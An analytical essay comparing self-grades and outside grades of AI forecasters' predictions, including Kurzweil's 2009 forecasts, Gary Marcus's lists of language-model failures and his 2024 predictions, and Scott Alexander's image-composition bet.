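# Outside audits of AI skeptics' self-graded predictions, and the disputes over the grades

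## Self-graded prediction lists and how outsiders check them

Some public commentators on artificial intelligence publish predictions with dates attached and later report how well they did. A self-grade is a forecaster's verdict on their own prediction, and an outside grade is a verdict on the same prediction by someone else, often a blogger or a group of volunteers. Both kinds of grader try to decide the prediction's resolution, which is whether it came true, failed, or can't be judged. This is easy when the forecaster wrote down resolution criteria, the conditions that settle the matter, in advance. Few forecasters do, so two people can read the same prediction, look at the same facts, and reach different verdicts in good faith.

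Much of the outside checking has focused on three skeptics who doubt that AI will deliver what its makers promise, or as soon as they promise it. One of them, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, publishes a list of predictions for the coming year in his newsletter each year. He gave himself seven out of seven for 2024 and counted sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct.

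On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once ran MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the robot maker iRobot, published predictions with specific dates about self-driving cars, AI and space travel. He promised to review them every New Year's Day for 32 years. He colours each date that has come due according to whether he was right, too pessimistic or too optimistic (Brooks, 2022, *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*).

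Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter and runs a public relations firm, makes frequent predictions with great confidence but does not appear to publish a yearly scorecard. The programmer Dan Luu compiled a list of Zitron's predictions in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026). Luu asked ChatGPT to suggest predictions, read the posts behind them, and found that nearly all the ones he scored were wrong.

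### Kurzweil's 86 percent

AI optimists can also be generous in grading their own predictions. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, expects computing power to grow exponentially until machines overtake human intelligence. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, written in the 1990s, described the world as it would be in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 and marked 115 of them correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 127 of the 147, or 86 percent.

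Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, repeated that figure in an article on Kurzweil's forecasts. The university charged $15,000 for a nine-day course, and IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* pointed out that such ventures depend on the credibility of Kurzweil's vision.

Luu's *futurist predictions* (2022) put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 percent, twelve years after Kurzweil graded himself at 86 percent. The two figures cover different sets of predictions, although Luu writes in his later essay on Zitron that the 7 percent covers "the exact predictions" behind the 86. Luu graded Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions, which Diamandis had linked to, as it stood when Diamandis's article appeared. Its entries run from 1985 to 2019. Only about fifteen are dated 2009, and the largest group concerns 2019, which nobody could have graded in 2010. Luu thought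 59 entries were fit to rate and judged that four had come true. When he included some arguable ones, he got seven out of 62, or 11 percent.

*Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), which Stuart Armstrong posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, offers a fairer comparison because it used the same book and target year as Kurzweil. Armstrong split the text into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale (true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false, false). Forty-two percent of their ratings were true or weakly true, and 46 percent were false or weakly false. A second group, which Malo Bourgon organised on the volunteering site Youtopia, was harsher, at 30 percent and 57 percent. Luu thinks little of these data because he counted only 506 ratings from the first group, about three per statement, and most volunteers skipped around. Still, Armstrong found that the result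 barely changed when he gave each volunteer equal weight. He concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment".

Grades for the 2009 predictions range from roughly 30 to 86 percent. That gap is wide, but much smaller than the twelve-to-one ratio between the more famous pair of numbers. Much of the remaining difference comes from Luu's different list and stricter rules.

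### The steps of an audit

A grader who turns a book chapter into a percentage has to choose the claims, decide what each one means, gather evidence, score each claim and add up the scores. Kurzweil's graders differed at every step.

People can disagree about how many predictions a book contains. Kurzweil first counted 108 for 2009 and later 147, while Armstrong counted 172 in the same book. How the statements are divided affects the score because many of them combine several predictions, some of which can be right and others wrong. For example, Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be "predominantly conventional". One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true. The statement is a miss if it counts as one prediction, but if it counts as two, Kurzweil also gets a hit for predicting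 that local roads would stay mostly the same. Another commenter noted that a forecaster can predict the growth of computing power once, or separately for laptops, supercomputers and algorithms, and so get several hits or several misses for a single bet.

Graders also disagree about what counts as a prediction. For Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine* (2022), the consultancy Arb Research searched about a third of the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, using pattern-matching and then reading by hand, and scored every prediction it could find. Luu objected that some of the "unambiguously right" ones predicted nothing. One was a string of questions about what computers might do to professional sport. Another said that something "may well" happen, which no event could refute. He refuses to grade such sentences, which is defensible but also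 removes from the record the places where a forecaster admitted to being unsure.

A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out that "X is Y" can mean that X is always, usually, commonly or sometimes Y, or Y at least once. Kurzweil tends towards the weaker readings and Luu towards the stronger ones. For example, Kurzweil marked his prediction that cables are disappearing as correct, arguing that he never said they would be gone, while Luu marked it wrong because cables had not come close to disappearing even by 2022. The verb alone allows either reading, but the next sentence in the book fits Kurzweil's less well, since it describes displays, printers, microphones and pointing devices all communicating by short-range wireless.

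Kurzweil also defends his prediction about displays that project images onto the eye. He points out that units of the US Army used them and that he had not said they would be common. Luu, grading a similar prediction about displays built into eyeglasses, replies that pilots already wore head-mounted displays in 1999, so such limited use cannot make the prediction a success. Luu's argument is stronger, because if a few specialised users are enough, the prediction was already true when Kurzweil made it.

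Luu graded strictly, but he used Wikipedia's paraphrases instead of Kurzweil's book. Kurzweil wrote that computers with high-resolution displays would come in many sizes, the smallest being "rings and pins and credit cards" and the largest a slim book. Wikipedia paraphrased this as a statement that people use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marked it wrong because only the book-sized computers had arrived and the sentence uses "and", not "or". Kurzweil called his original prediction essentially correct, citing e-readers, a wrist computer and music players not much larger than a credit card. He cited no ring-sized computer, so the prediction still fails under the original wording, but an auditor whose grade depends on a single word should use the original text.

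Graders also disagree about facts. Kurzweil conceded that nobody could buy a translating telephone in June 2009, then listed several translation apps on sale by the end of that year and called the technology popular. Luu, judging an earlier version of the same forecast, described such translation as "basically hopeless in 2010". The products existed, but the two disagree about whether they worked. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suspected that volunteers tend not to know about the newest technology and that Kurzweil tends to think it more advanced and widespread than it is. He proposed showing the volunteers Kurzweil's evidence to see whether they changed their minds, which would have been a good test.

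Luu also left a few entries unresolved, including one on nanoscale machines, because the rest of the record was so poor that he didn't care to look them up. Three or four more successes could not have raised the score from 7 percent to anywhere near 86 percent, but with only four successes making up that 7 percent, each additional one would have added well over a percentage point.

A grader who allows only "true" and "false" will be harder on most forecasters than one who gives partial credit. Kurzweil predicted that people would create most text by dictating to a computer. He admits that they did not, which makes the prediction false on a strict reading, but he grades it "partially correct" because dictation software had begun to sell.

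Kurzweil graded 12 of his predictions "essentially correct" when they had not yet come true but he thought they were likely to within a year or two. He explains the category with a $20,000 bet he made with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test, by conversing well enough to be taken for a person, before the end of 2029. If a machine first passed in 2033, Kapor would win the money, but Kurzweil says his own vision would still be the essentially correct one, because his critics think he is wrong by centuries. He has a point, since a forecast that misses by four years can be far more useful than one that misses by a hundred. But the 12 grades depend on another forecast by Kurzweil, that the predictions will soon come true.

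None of these scales accounts for how difficult a prediction was. The predictions Luu marked as true were mostly dull, such as that the world economy would not collapse and that cochlear implants would be widely used. To credit a forecaster properly, a grader needs to know what an ordinary informed forecaster or a prediction market expected at the time. When Armstrong wrote that even 30 percent was well above chance, his readers asked what chance would be for statements like these. He replied that there was no decent way to establish a base rate.

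Two graders who agree on every verdict can still publish different totals, for instance because they leave different predictions out of the denominator. Luu dropped predictions he considered undefined, including one that a $1,000 computer would perform a trillion calculations per second, which he granted was "technically true".

The other reason is how a grader combines several people's votes. Armstrong later repeated his exercise on 105 of Kurzweil's statements about 2019, with 34 volunteers. Karnofsky took the results to mean that 12 percent were true. Luu protested that this figure came from pooling every vote on every statement, and that if one averages the votes for each statement separately, only three of the 105 round to "true". A reply on LessWrong, *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions* (2022), reran the numbers after removing volunteers with large gaps in their answers:

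| Rule for calling a statement true | True statements out of 105 |
|---|---|
| Average vote below 1.5 (1 = true, 5 = false) | 3 |
| Median vote is "true" | 6 |
| Average vote below 2 | 8 |
| Most common vote is "true" | 14 |

Kurzweil's score for 2019 therefore runs from 3 to 13 percent without a single volunteer changing a vote.

### Three charges against a grade

An outsider who rejects a self-grade usually has one of three complaints, which people often confuse. To see the difference, suppose a columnist makes predictions about a new tram line.

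Suppose a forecaster writes that a tram "will be popular". A year later it runs half empty on weekdays and full on Saturdays, and she claims a hit because of the Saturdays. This is charitable resolution, which means choosing a reading of a vague prediction under which it came true. Her sentence permits that reading. The fault, if there is one, is that she wrote something so vague and then gave herself full marks for it.

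Now suppose she wrote that the tram would not open this year, and it starts carrying passengers in November. She says she was right because by "open" she meant the mayor's official ceremony in January. This is reinterpreted wording, because the sentence was clear enough when she wrote it and she has given "open" a meaning that few readers would have found there.

Finally, suppose she wrote that the tram would not carry 10,000 passengers a day by December, and it carries 12,000. She accepts the figure but says the real test is whether the line covers its costs. This is moving the goalposts, because she keeps the wording of her prediction but changes, after the fact, what would count as success or failure.

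Critics could make all three charges against Kurzweil, though some would be fairer than others. His verdict on the cables is a fairly mild case of charitable resolution. The charge of reinterpreted wording fits his claim that people would typically have a dozen networked computers "on and around their bodies". Kurzweil reached nearly a dozen by counting the printer on the desk. He expected to pass a dozen soon because new chips had several processing cores, and he counted each core as a computer. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out that a multicore processor is only one computer, and that this was also true in 1990.

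Grading a late prediction "essentially correct" looks like changing its terms after the deadline has passed. Kurzweil answers that he specified his predictions by decade, not by year, so a miss of a year or two was always within the terms. That defense depends on what he told readers in the 1990s, which an auditor can check only against the original book.

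## Lists of tasks that language models failed, 2020–2025

The charge that Marcus moves the goalposts grew out of lists of simple questions that language models got wrong. He published the first list in January 2020, in The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*. GPT-2, an OpenAI program, continued a piece of text, the prompt, by predicting which words would come next. Marcus gave it sentences that any adult could finish. When a prompt described putting two trophies on a table and adding another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. For four plates with one cookie each, it gave a total of 24 cookies. It wrote that a speaker from the Greek island of Mykonos spoke "fluent Creole", although it had correctly matched Athens with Greek.

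Marcus treated GPT-2 as a test of the view, which he traced to John Locke, that a mind can learn almost everything from experience and needs hardly any built-in structure. OpenAI had trained the program on 40 gigabytes of text, but it still could not follow a simple sequence of events. He called this failure a clear sign that it was "time to consider investing in different approaches".

OpenAI announced a much larger successor, GPT-3, in May 2020. In *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, a LessWrong user asked GPT-3 to answer Marcus's old questions as Stephen Hawking and found that it handled them all well. That August, Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published six new failures in MIT Technology Review's *GPT-3, Bloviator*. In one, a host wants to move a dining table that is wider than the doorway. GPT-3 had him remove the door, cut the door in half with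 a table saw and take away the top half. In another, someone with a bad cold drinks cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it, and GPT-3's continuation was "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis concluded that more data made the model's language more fluent but did not produce "trustworthy intelligence".

### How Marcus and Davis chose the GPT-3 failures

The blogger nostalgebraist objected to how Marcus and Davis had selected their GPT-3 examples, and the pair's own notes support much of the objection. OpenAI had not given them access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran 157 tests for them. In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis explained that they designed the prompts to be difficult. They first tried the prompts on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped every prompt that the game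 answered reasonably, keeping no record of those. Even after this filtering, GPT-3 succeeded on 71 tests, failed 70 and gave flawed answers to 16. Marcus and Davis called these totals "essentially meaningless" and urged other researchers not to use the collection to measure progress.

Summers-Stay ran most of the prompts twice, once with a setting that always picks the most likely continuation and once with one that allows some randomness. For at least two of the six published failures, the other run succeeded. In one of these, GPT-3's failed continuation described sawing a door in half, while the successful one described taking the table apart. In the other, about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, one continuation turned to the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. In the second, the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. The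 article included only the failures and linked to the full results.

A commenter on *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3* complained more generally that critics make the model look bad by using poor prompts and settings. With randomness turned off, an unlucky prompt gets the same wrong answer every time, even if GPT-3 would nearly always get it right when allowed to generate several answers and rank them. This is a good reply to the claim that a single failure proves GPT-3 lacks some piece of knowledge, but a weaker one to the claim that GPT-3 is unreliable, because a model that gets a question right on one run and wrong on the next is unreliable. Marcus and Davis had also anticipated the point about prompts, and answered that users can't know in advance which wording will work.

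### Alexander's retest and the full rerun

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, described a cycle in *My Bet*. In this cycle, a company releases an impressive AI, and somebody, "usually Gary Marcus", shows that it fails at trivial tasks and argues that those tasks require true intelligence. A year or two later a bigger model does them easily, and the critics find slightly harder ones. Alexander therefore expected that the next model would probably fix whatever failures Marcus listed. He concluded that none of the examples showed that machines lack real intelligence, but he did not conclude that Marcus was wrong to say they do.

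To support this, Alexander gave nine of the GPT-2 failures to the newest version of GPT-3 and judged that it got between five and seven right. It now counted three trophies and four cookies, and gave Greek as the language of a speaker from Mykonos. It still failed a question about keys left in a pub, answering that they were in the speaker's purse. Alexander also tried similar questions of his own to check whether OpenAI had added the right answers by hand, and decided that it hadn't. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) raised the same suspicion, describing a question about Donald Trump's tweets that had once drawn nonsense about corn and krill prices and now got the same sensible answer every time.

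Alexander gave the newer version 4.5 out of 6 on the published GPT-3 failures. Marcus replied the next day in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, agreeing that newer models were more likely to answer any given question correctly but arguing that the general problems remained. He thought these models had been trained on more examples of how people string words together but still had no model of the world those words describe. He also passed on Davis's objection that Alexander had retested only the questions GPT-3 got wrong and so could find improvements but no new mistakes.

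Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, then ran 80 of their examples, including the six that Alexander had used:

| Problem | Published answer, 2020 | Alexander's mark, 2022 | Davis and Marcus's mark, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grape juice in cranberry juice | The drinker dies | Right | Flawed |
| Table wider than the doorway | Saw the door in half | Right | Success |
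| Lawyer whose suit is stained | Wear a bathing suit to court | Half credit | Failure |
| Clothes left at the dry cleaner's | "I have a lot of clothes" | Right | Success |
| A present for Jack, who already has a top | "He will get a top" | Wrong | Failure |
| Lemonade stirred with a cigarette | A cremation association | Right | Success |

GPT-3 gave Davis and Marcus slightly different answers from those it gave Alexander, but they also marked more strictly. In both versions of the lawyer's story, the lawyer wears the bathing suit and hopes that the court will understand. Alexander gave half credit because GPT-3's answer identified this as a bad idea. Davis and Marcus gave none, partly because their version included the claim that a court might allow it in hot weather.

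They found that GPT-3 succeeded on 50 percent of the whole set, up from 45 percent in 2020, but that it had got worse on some questions. For example, when asked how many frogs are on a log after two of six leave and three join, it correctly answered seven in 2020 but now answered five.

Davis was right about Alexander's method. Two of Alexander's four clear successes were on problems, the table and the cigarette, that GPT-3 had already solved in 2020 at the other setting, so at least part of the improvement he found could have been luck. But the rise from 45 to 50 percent is also poor evidence, because it comes from the collection that Marcus and Davis had told others not to use for this purpose. Their marking also hid some progress. They marked as wrong an answer about eating soup without a spoon whose only flaw was a suggestion to ask for a fork, and they acknowledged that GPT-3 now gave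 far fewer bizarre answers.

In 2023 a LessWrong user gave GPT-4 all fifteen questions from Alexander's essay and reported in *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* that it answered every one correctly. Later references to Marcus's "list of 15" GPT-3 failures seem to come from this post, although nine of the fifteen were GPT-2 failures.

One commenter on the post suspected that OpenAI had included Marcus's questions in the training data. Another replied that blog posts about the questions mostly repeated GPT-3's wrong answers, so training on those posts would not obviously teach a model the right ones. A third had changed the details of a couple of the questions and found that GPT-4 did just as well. This is a better test than repeating the original questions, though the sample is very small.

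### What would have counted against Marcus

Marcus told Alexander that large language models, unless combined with systems that use explicit symbols and rules, are "inherently weak at understanding the physical and psychological world". He added, "If that ever changes, I can retire." In principle, a model that stopped making mistakes about the physical and psychological world would count against the claim, but Marcus did not say how rare the mistakes would have to become or who would decide.

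Marcus and Davis had already offered Elon Musk a bet. Marcus then offered to bet Alexander that he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning in GPT-4 within a day if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access. Alexander declined because he also expected them to find many. Both men's theories predicted that result, so it would have been little evidence for either.

Alexander's own forecasts addressed the disagreement more directly, since Marcus would have reason to give both much lower odds. Alexander gave a 66 percent chance that before 2030 a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and suggested a contest against a ten-year-old as one way to check. He had already put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73 percent, compared with 63 percent for GPT-3. He also gave a 66 percent chance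 that the first generally accepted human-level AI would descend from the deep learning behind GPT-3, without people deliberately adding the symbolic systems that Marcus favours.

The LessWrong user who gave GPT-4 the fifteen questions wanted Marcus to write new prompts that GPT-4 would fail and GPT-5 would mostly still fail. A commenter on the post argued that if some class of problems will stay hard for these models, someone should be able to build a benchmark that they keep failing. Either test would have worked if someone had fixed the questions, or the method for writing them, in advance and kept the questions secret. If successive models had then steadily improved on new questions of the same kind, that would have been strong evidence against an inherent weakness.

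A defender of Marcus in the same discussion pointed out that nobody has a complete list of what makes up human intelligence. If someone calls a model generally intelligent, a critic may fairly name any important ability it lacks, even if the critic named a different one last year. This is a good defence of the claim that AI is not yet generally intelligent, but a weaker defence of Marcus's claim that language models cannot become so on their own. That claim is a prediction about future models, so it needs some account of what they will keep failing at.

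In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, the psychologist Steven Pinker defended him on different grounds. Pinker argued that even if each new model avoided the last one's mistakes, this would not show that human language works like GPT or that the models were approaching general intelligence. He is right that a machine can pass a short test for the wrong reasons. But people who treat each failure as evidence that a model doesn't understand the world should treat success on new questions as at least some evidence that it does.

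Whether Marcus moved the goalposts depends on what he originally claimed. He says his standard has not changed since *Rebooting AI*, his 2019 book with Davis. His 2020 articles did not promise that a model that could count cookies or move a table would understand the world, so he broke no promise when a later model did both. The more serious problem is that he used the failures to support a sweeping conclusion without ever writing down resolution criteria for it.

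### Todd's complaint in February 2025

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, accused Marcus in February 2025 of denying abilities that AI already had. Marcus had asked ChatGPT a series of questions, found mistakes and called the excitement about human-level AI a "madness" of crowds. According to Todd, Marcus had used the free version, which ran on GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. Todd paid $20 a month for o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem before it answers.

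Marcus had asked GPT-4o for a table of US states with their population, area and median household income, and it left several states out. Todd found that o1 listed all fifty and correctly added a column for population density. Marcus had also asked for the number of vowels in the names of Canadian provinces. Todd asked about US states instead, and that also worked. He conceded that the tables probably contained some errors and agreed with Marcus that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, did not yet work well.

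Marcus's examples were fair evidence about the product that most people used for free, but his conclusion was about AI in general, and they were poor evidence of what AI could do in early 2025. The handful of correct tables in Todd's test shows that o1 could do these tasks but is little evidence of how often it would fail at others.

Commenters discussed Marcus's character as much as his tests. One said Marcus admits mistakes when people point them out without attacking him, and is often happy to change his mind, but thought posts like Todd's made this less likely. Another had engaged with Marcus three or four times and found him frustrating and in bad faith each time. Todd said he had felt unsure about the post after publishing it, and that he and Marcus had since smoothed things over on Twitter.

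### The seven predictions about GPT-4

Marcus did make dated predictions about one model. In December 2022, some months before GPT-4 came out, Marcus, in *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-4*, guaranteed that it would blow people's minds and then made "seven dark predictions":

1. GPT-4 would still make a significant number of stupid errors, and people would struggle to predict when.
2. Its reasoning about the physical, psychological and mathematical world would remain unreliable. It would solve many items from earlier tests but trip up on longer and more complex ones, and nobody could trust its medical advice.
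3. It would still commonly "hallucinate", producing fluent falsehoods. Its safeguards would be too weak at some times and too strict at others, and bad actors would eventually copy much of it.
4. Programmers could not simply connect it to a database or virtual assistant and get predictable results.
5. It would not be a general intelligence. Without outside aids it could not beat Cicero, Meta's program for the board game Diplomacy, or reliably drive a car.
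6. Alignment, or getting machines to do what humans want, would remain unsolved, and people would find examples of hidden bias within days or months.
7. Building bigger models would help only up to a point. Within a decade the field would turn to combining them with other techniques, and trustworthy general AI would come from more structured systems with explicit tools for reasoning.

In his New Year review for 2025, Marcus wrote that his seven predictions had "largely held true" for every model released in 2024, with the last still pending. He had made them about GPT-4 alone, so he was claiming more than he had predicted. He did not grade them one by one or explain what "largely" left out.

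A reader of Marcus's newsletter graded what appear to be the first four predictions and was much less generous. He said the prediction of stupid errors was technically not wrong, but was worded so that it could hardly be wrong. He counted the one about reasoning as a failure because the model could answer physics questions and find its way through a maze. He marked the one about hallucinations wrong because they had become much rarer, though he conceded that "common" was undefined. He marked the one about connecting the model to other programs as probably wrong because he had seen an advertisement for exactly that.

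The reader is right that the wording is vague, but his evidence does not establish any of the three failures he marked. A model can answer physics questions and still reason unreliably, and hallucinations can remain common even as they become rarer. An advertisement is not enough to show whether a product works predictably, which the reader partly conceded when he added that time would tell.

Marcus has a better claim to credit for one of the several forecasts in his second prediction. He wrote that GPT-4 would solve many of the specific items from earlier tests, and it solved all fifteen that Alexander had collected. Marcus had accepted Alexander's argument and no longer expected new models to fail on his old examples.

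Most of Marcus's other predictions were safe and earn him little credit. Alexander, who was far more optimistic about language models, had refused six months earlier to bet against GPT-4 making many mistakes. The seventh prediction was riskier, but people could argue for years about whether it came true. Todd regards reasoning models such as o1 as language models with a lot of extra training, while someone on Marcus's side could call them a move away from pure scaling. Part of the prediction also concerns what historians will write in 2043.

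### Alexander's own early victory

Alexander had made a bet of his own in June 2022, and he graded himself too generously. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 often muddled its instructions, for example by putting lipstick on an astronaut when the user had asked for it on a fox. Alexander expected slightly better models to fix this. Vitor, a commenter, thought a fix required a real model of the world and that truly solving the problem might be as hard as building human-level AI.

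They agreed on five prompts, including the astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick and a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail. A model could make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win $100 if, by 1 June 2025, at least one of the ten was "correct in every particular" for three of the five prompts. If they disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide.

Three months later he announced the result in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022). He thought Google's Imagen had got three scenes right: a cat in a top hat, the llama, and a farmer with a red basketball. (Imagen did not generate people, so robots replaced them, as the bet allowed.) His readers objected, and the data-labelling company Surge AI had its staff check the pictures. They accepted only the cat. They thought the llama's bell looked more like a globe, the robot didn't look much like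 a farmer, and the basketball was closer to orange than red.

The wiki entry *Edwin Chen*, named after Surge's founder, records that Alexander withdrew his claim, apologised to Vitor and added the episode to the Mistakes page on his blog. The terms of this bet were much clearer than anything in Marcus's seven predictions, but Alexander had still given himself credit for two too many of the five prompts.

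Other forecasters were also too optimistic. The 85 people who forecast on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) together put the chance at 90 percent. When Surge AI tested the newest models in January 2024, the best, DALL-E 3, got two of the five right, and some users of prediction markets were furious with Chen. At the end of 2024, a LessWrong user gave Google's Imagen 3 four out of five in *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*. Alexander gave three out of five to Imagen 3 pictures from that December. Either score would have won the bet, but Alexander could not reach Chen to confirm the win and decided to wait for the deadline.

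On 1 June 2025 ChatGPT 4o got all five right on the first try. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander reported that Gwern agreed he had won. Gwern was willing to call the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint, but the bet no longer depended on the ball.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted the result of the bet but disputed Alexander's interpretation of it. Alexander had opened his post by describing the bet as one on whether AI would "master image compositionality", the ability to build a scene correctly from its parts. In 2022, when he wrongly thought he had won, he had been careful not to claim that Imagen had fully mastered it. Marcus argued that five prompts, public for three years, could not show mastery, and that companies might have trained their models on them. He asked 4o for a stage with five figures, including a one-armed person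 and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander's post had also included a more elaborate picture of a fox that 4o couldn't get quite right.

Marcus predicted that failures like the one on the stage would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, and asked Alexander if he wanted another bet.

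## Gary Marcus's seven predictions for 2024

Marcus's core predictions for 2024 came to fewer than forty words. He posted them on Twitter on 10 March of that year, when GPT-4 was almost a year old:

1. "7-10 GPT-4 level models".
2. "No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)".
3. "Price wars" among the companies that sell the models.
4. "Very little moat for anyone". A moat is a lasting advantage that protects a company from its rivals.
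5. "No robust solution to hallucinations".
6. "Modest lasting corporate adoption".
7. "Modest profits, split 7-10 ways".

In his New Year review, Marcus wrote that "all seven were pretty much right on the money". He said o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had announced in December but not yet released, might be an exception, and he excluded hardware makers such as Nvidia when counting profits. Elsewhere in the review, he claimed only partial credit for predicting that people would see 2024 as the year of AI disillusionment, and he said he had been "flat out wrong" about investors, who had just valued OpenAI at more than $150 billion.

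### Habryka's re-marking

Later in 2025 Marcus asked Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, to critique the seven predictions. Habryka used an inversion test, in which the grader states the opposite of a prediction and asks which of the two describes events better. He took the opposite of "price wars" to be that AI companies don't have to cut prices often to keep up with rivals. He also gave partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1.

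| Prediction | Marcus | Habryka | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–10 GPT-4-level models | 1 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| No massive advance | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Price wars | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Very little moat | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| No solution to hallucinations | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Modest lasting adoption | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Modest profits | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Total | 7 | 3.25 | 3.75 |

Habryka called 3.25 his best guess at a fair score. He thought someone could reasonably argue for 4, and that even 5 "wouldn't be completely crazy", though it would be a serious stretch.

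The inversion test is useful against vague predictions, because a prediction that fits events no better than its opposite deserves no credit. But the result depends on how the grader words the opposite, and Habryka's opposites were sometimes too narrow. His opposite of modest adoption was adoption either close to zero or among the fastest of any technology in US history. Brisk but not historic adoption would fit neither the prediction nor its opposite. For the moat prediction, the narrow opposite helped Marcus, because it described a leading AI company making large amounts of money without worrying much about competition, and few people would say that about any AI company in 2024.

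Marcus replied that the critique was "incredibly uncharitable" and that anyone could nitpick almost any set of predictions this way. He said he would gladly respond to a balanced investigation of his record going back to an article he wrote in 1998, but that this wasn't one. A commenter called robo was surprised to side with Marcus on almost every item. Others thought Habryka had made a real effort and that the predictions were so short that two people could easily read them differently.

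### How many models were at GPT-4's level

Marcus lost 0.65 points because he predicted "7-10" models and Habryka counted at least twenty. Habryka used a list compiled by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computation went into training AI models. The list covers models that took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Habryka picked out twenty for 2024, from eleven companies.

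That count may be too high. Epoch AI thinks one of the twenty models, o1-mini, probably falls below the threshold, and OpenAI did not release o3 until 2025. The threshold is also low, at about half the 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4 itself. Only eight of Habryka's twenty models have an estimate as high as GPT-4's, and a count of eight would fall within Marcus's predicted range. Epoch AI gives no figure for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.0 Pro, but all three probably reached GPT-4's level too. Including them raises the count to eleven, or ten without o3.

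However, as Habryka himself said, computation is a poor measure of a model's level, because developers learned to make better models with less of it. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took less computation than GPT-4 by Epoch AI's estimate, yet people who tested models closely rated it the first clear improvement on GPT-4. In *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) instead used Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard of language models. By the end of December, 70 models from 18 organisations ranked above the original GPT-4 there, so by that measure Marcus's number was far too low.

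Marcus may have meant companies, not individual models. He wrote in his last prediction that profits would be "split 7-10 ways", which suggests he was thinking of seven to ten competitors. Counting companies helps his case. On the social network Nostr, a user named lhl marked the first four predictions and called this one broadly right, listing nine companies besides OpenAI with models of GPT-4's class or better. That makes ten, just within the range. But Habryka's list has eleven companies and Willison's has eighteen.

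Marcus admitted that his number was too low, but said that only about two such models existed when he made the prediction, and that his forecast had surprised people. Two days before the tweet, Willison (2024), in *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken*, had named four new models from four companies that performed near or above GPT-4's level, all released in the previous four weeks. Willison added that not all of them clearly beat GPT-4, so a strict grader might have counted only two, but would then have to apply the same standard in December. Four releases in a month were also some reason to expect more than ten such models by the end of the year.

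One commenter thought that Marcus and Habryka had different baselines. Many of the people Habryka talked to had believed since mid-2023 that there would soon be dozens of GPT-4-level models, based on how much computation GPT-4 needed and how many chips Nvidia planned to make. Marcus's prediction of seven to ten sounded cautious to them, but ambitious to the people around Marcus. The commenter said Marcus should demand credit from anyone who had guessed lower, and that he would have won the point outright if he had written "7+".

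But he wrote "7-10", and another commenter saw no reason for him to complain about a grader holding him to an upper bound he had chosen. The original wording supports Habryka here. A mark of 0.35 seems fair for a forecast that got the direction right but the number wrong.

### GPT-5 as the yardstick

Marcus said that the zero for "No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)" annoyed him most. By his account, he took a risk by saying GPT-5 wasn't imminent when nearly everybody thought it was, and he named it as an explicit yardstick. GPT-5 did not become available to the public until 7 August 2025, according to Metaculus' *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (2024).

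Marcus and Habryka read the parenthesis differently. Marcus takes it to define a massive advance, so that without a GPT-5 there can't have been one. Habryka takes the prediction to be "no massive advance" and the parenthesis to be a comment on it. He gave no credit because reasoning models arrived in 2024, and he called them the biggest advance since roughly the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, in September and published test results for o3 in December.

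lhl also marked this prediction wrong and gave more evidence. The original GPT-4 could take in about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, while Google's Gemini could take in up to two million by the end of 2024. On one coding test, GPT-4 had scored about 8 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet now scored 18 points higher than GPT-4. This is only one test, but by that measure the improvement since GPT-4 was more than twice as large as the one that GPT-4 had brought.

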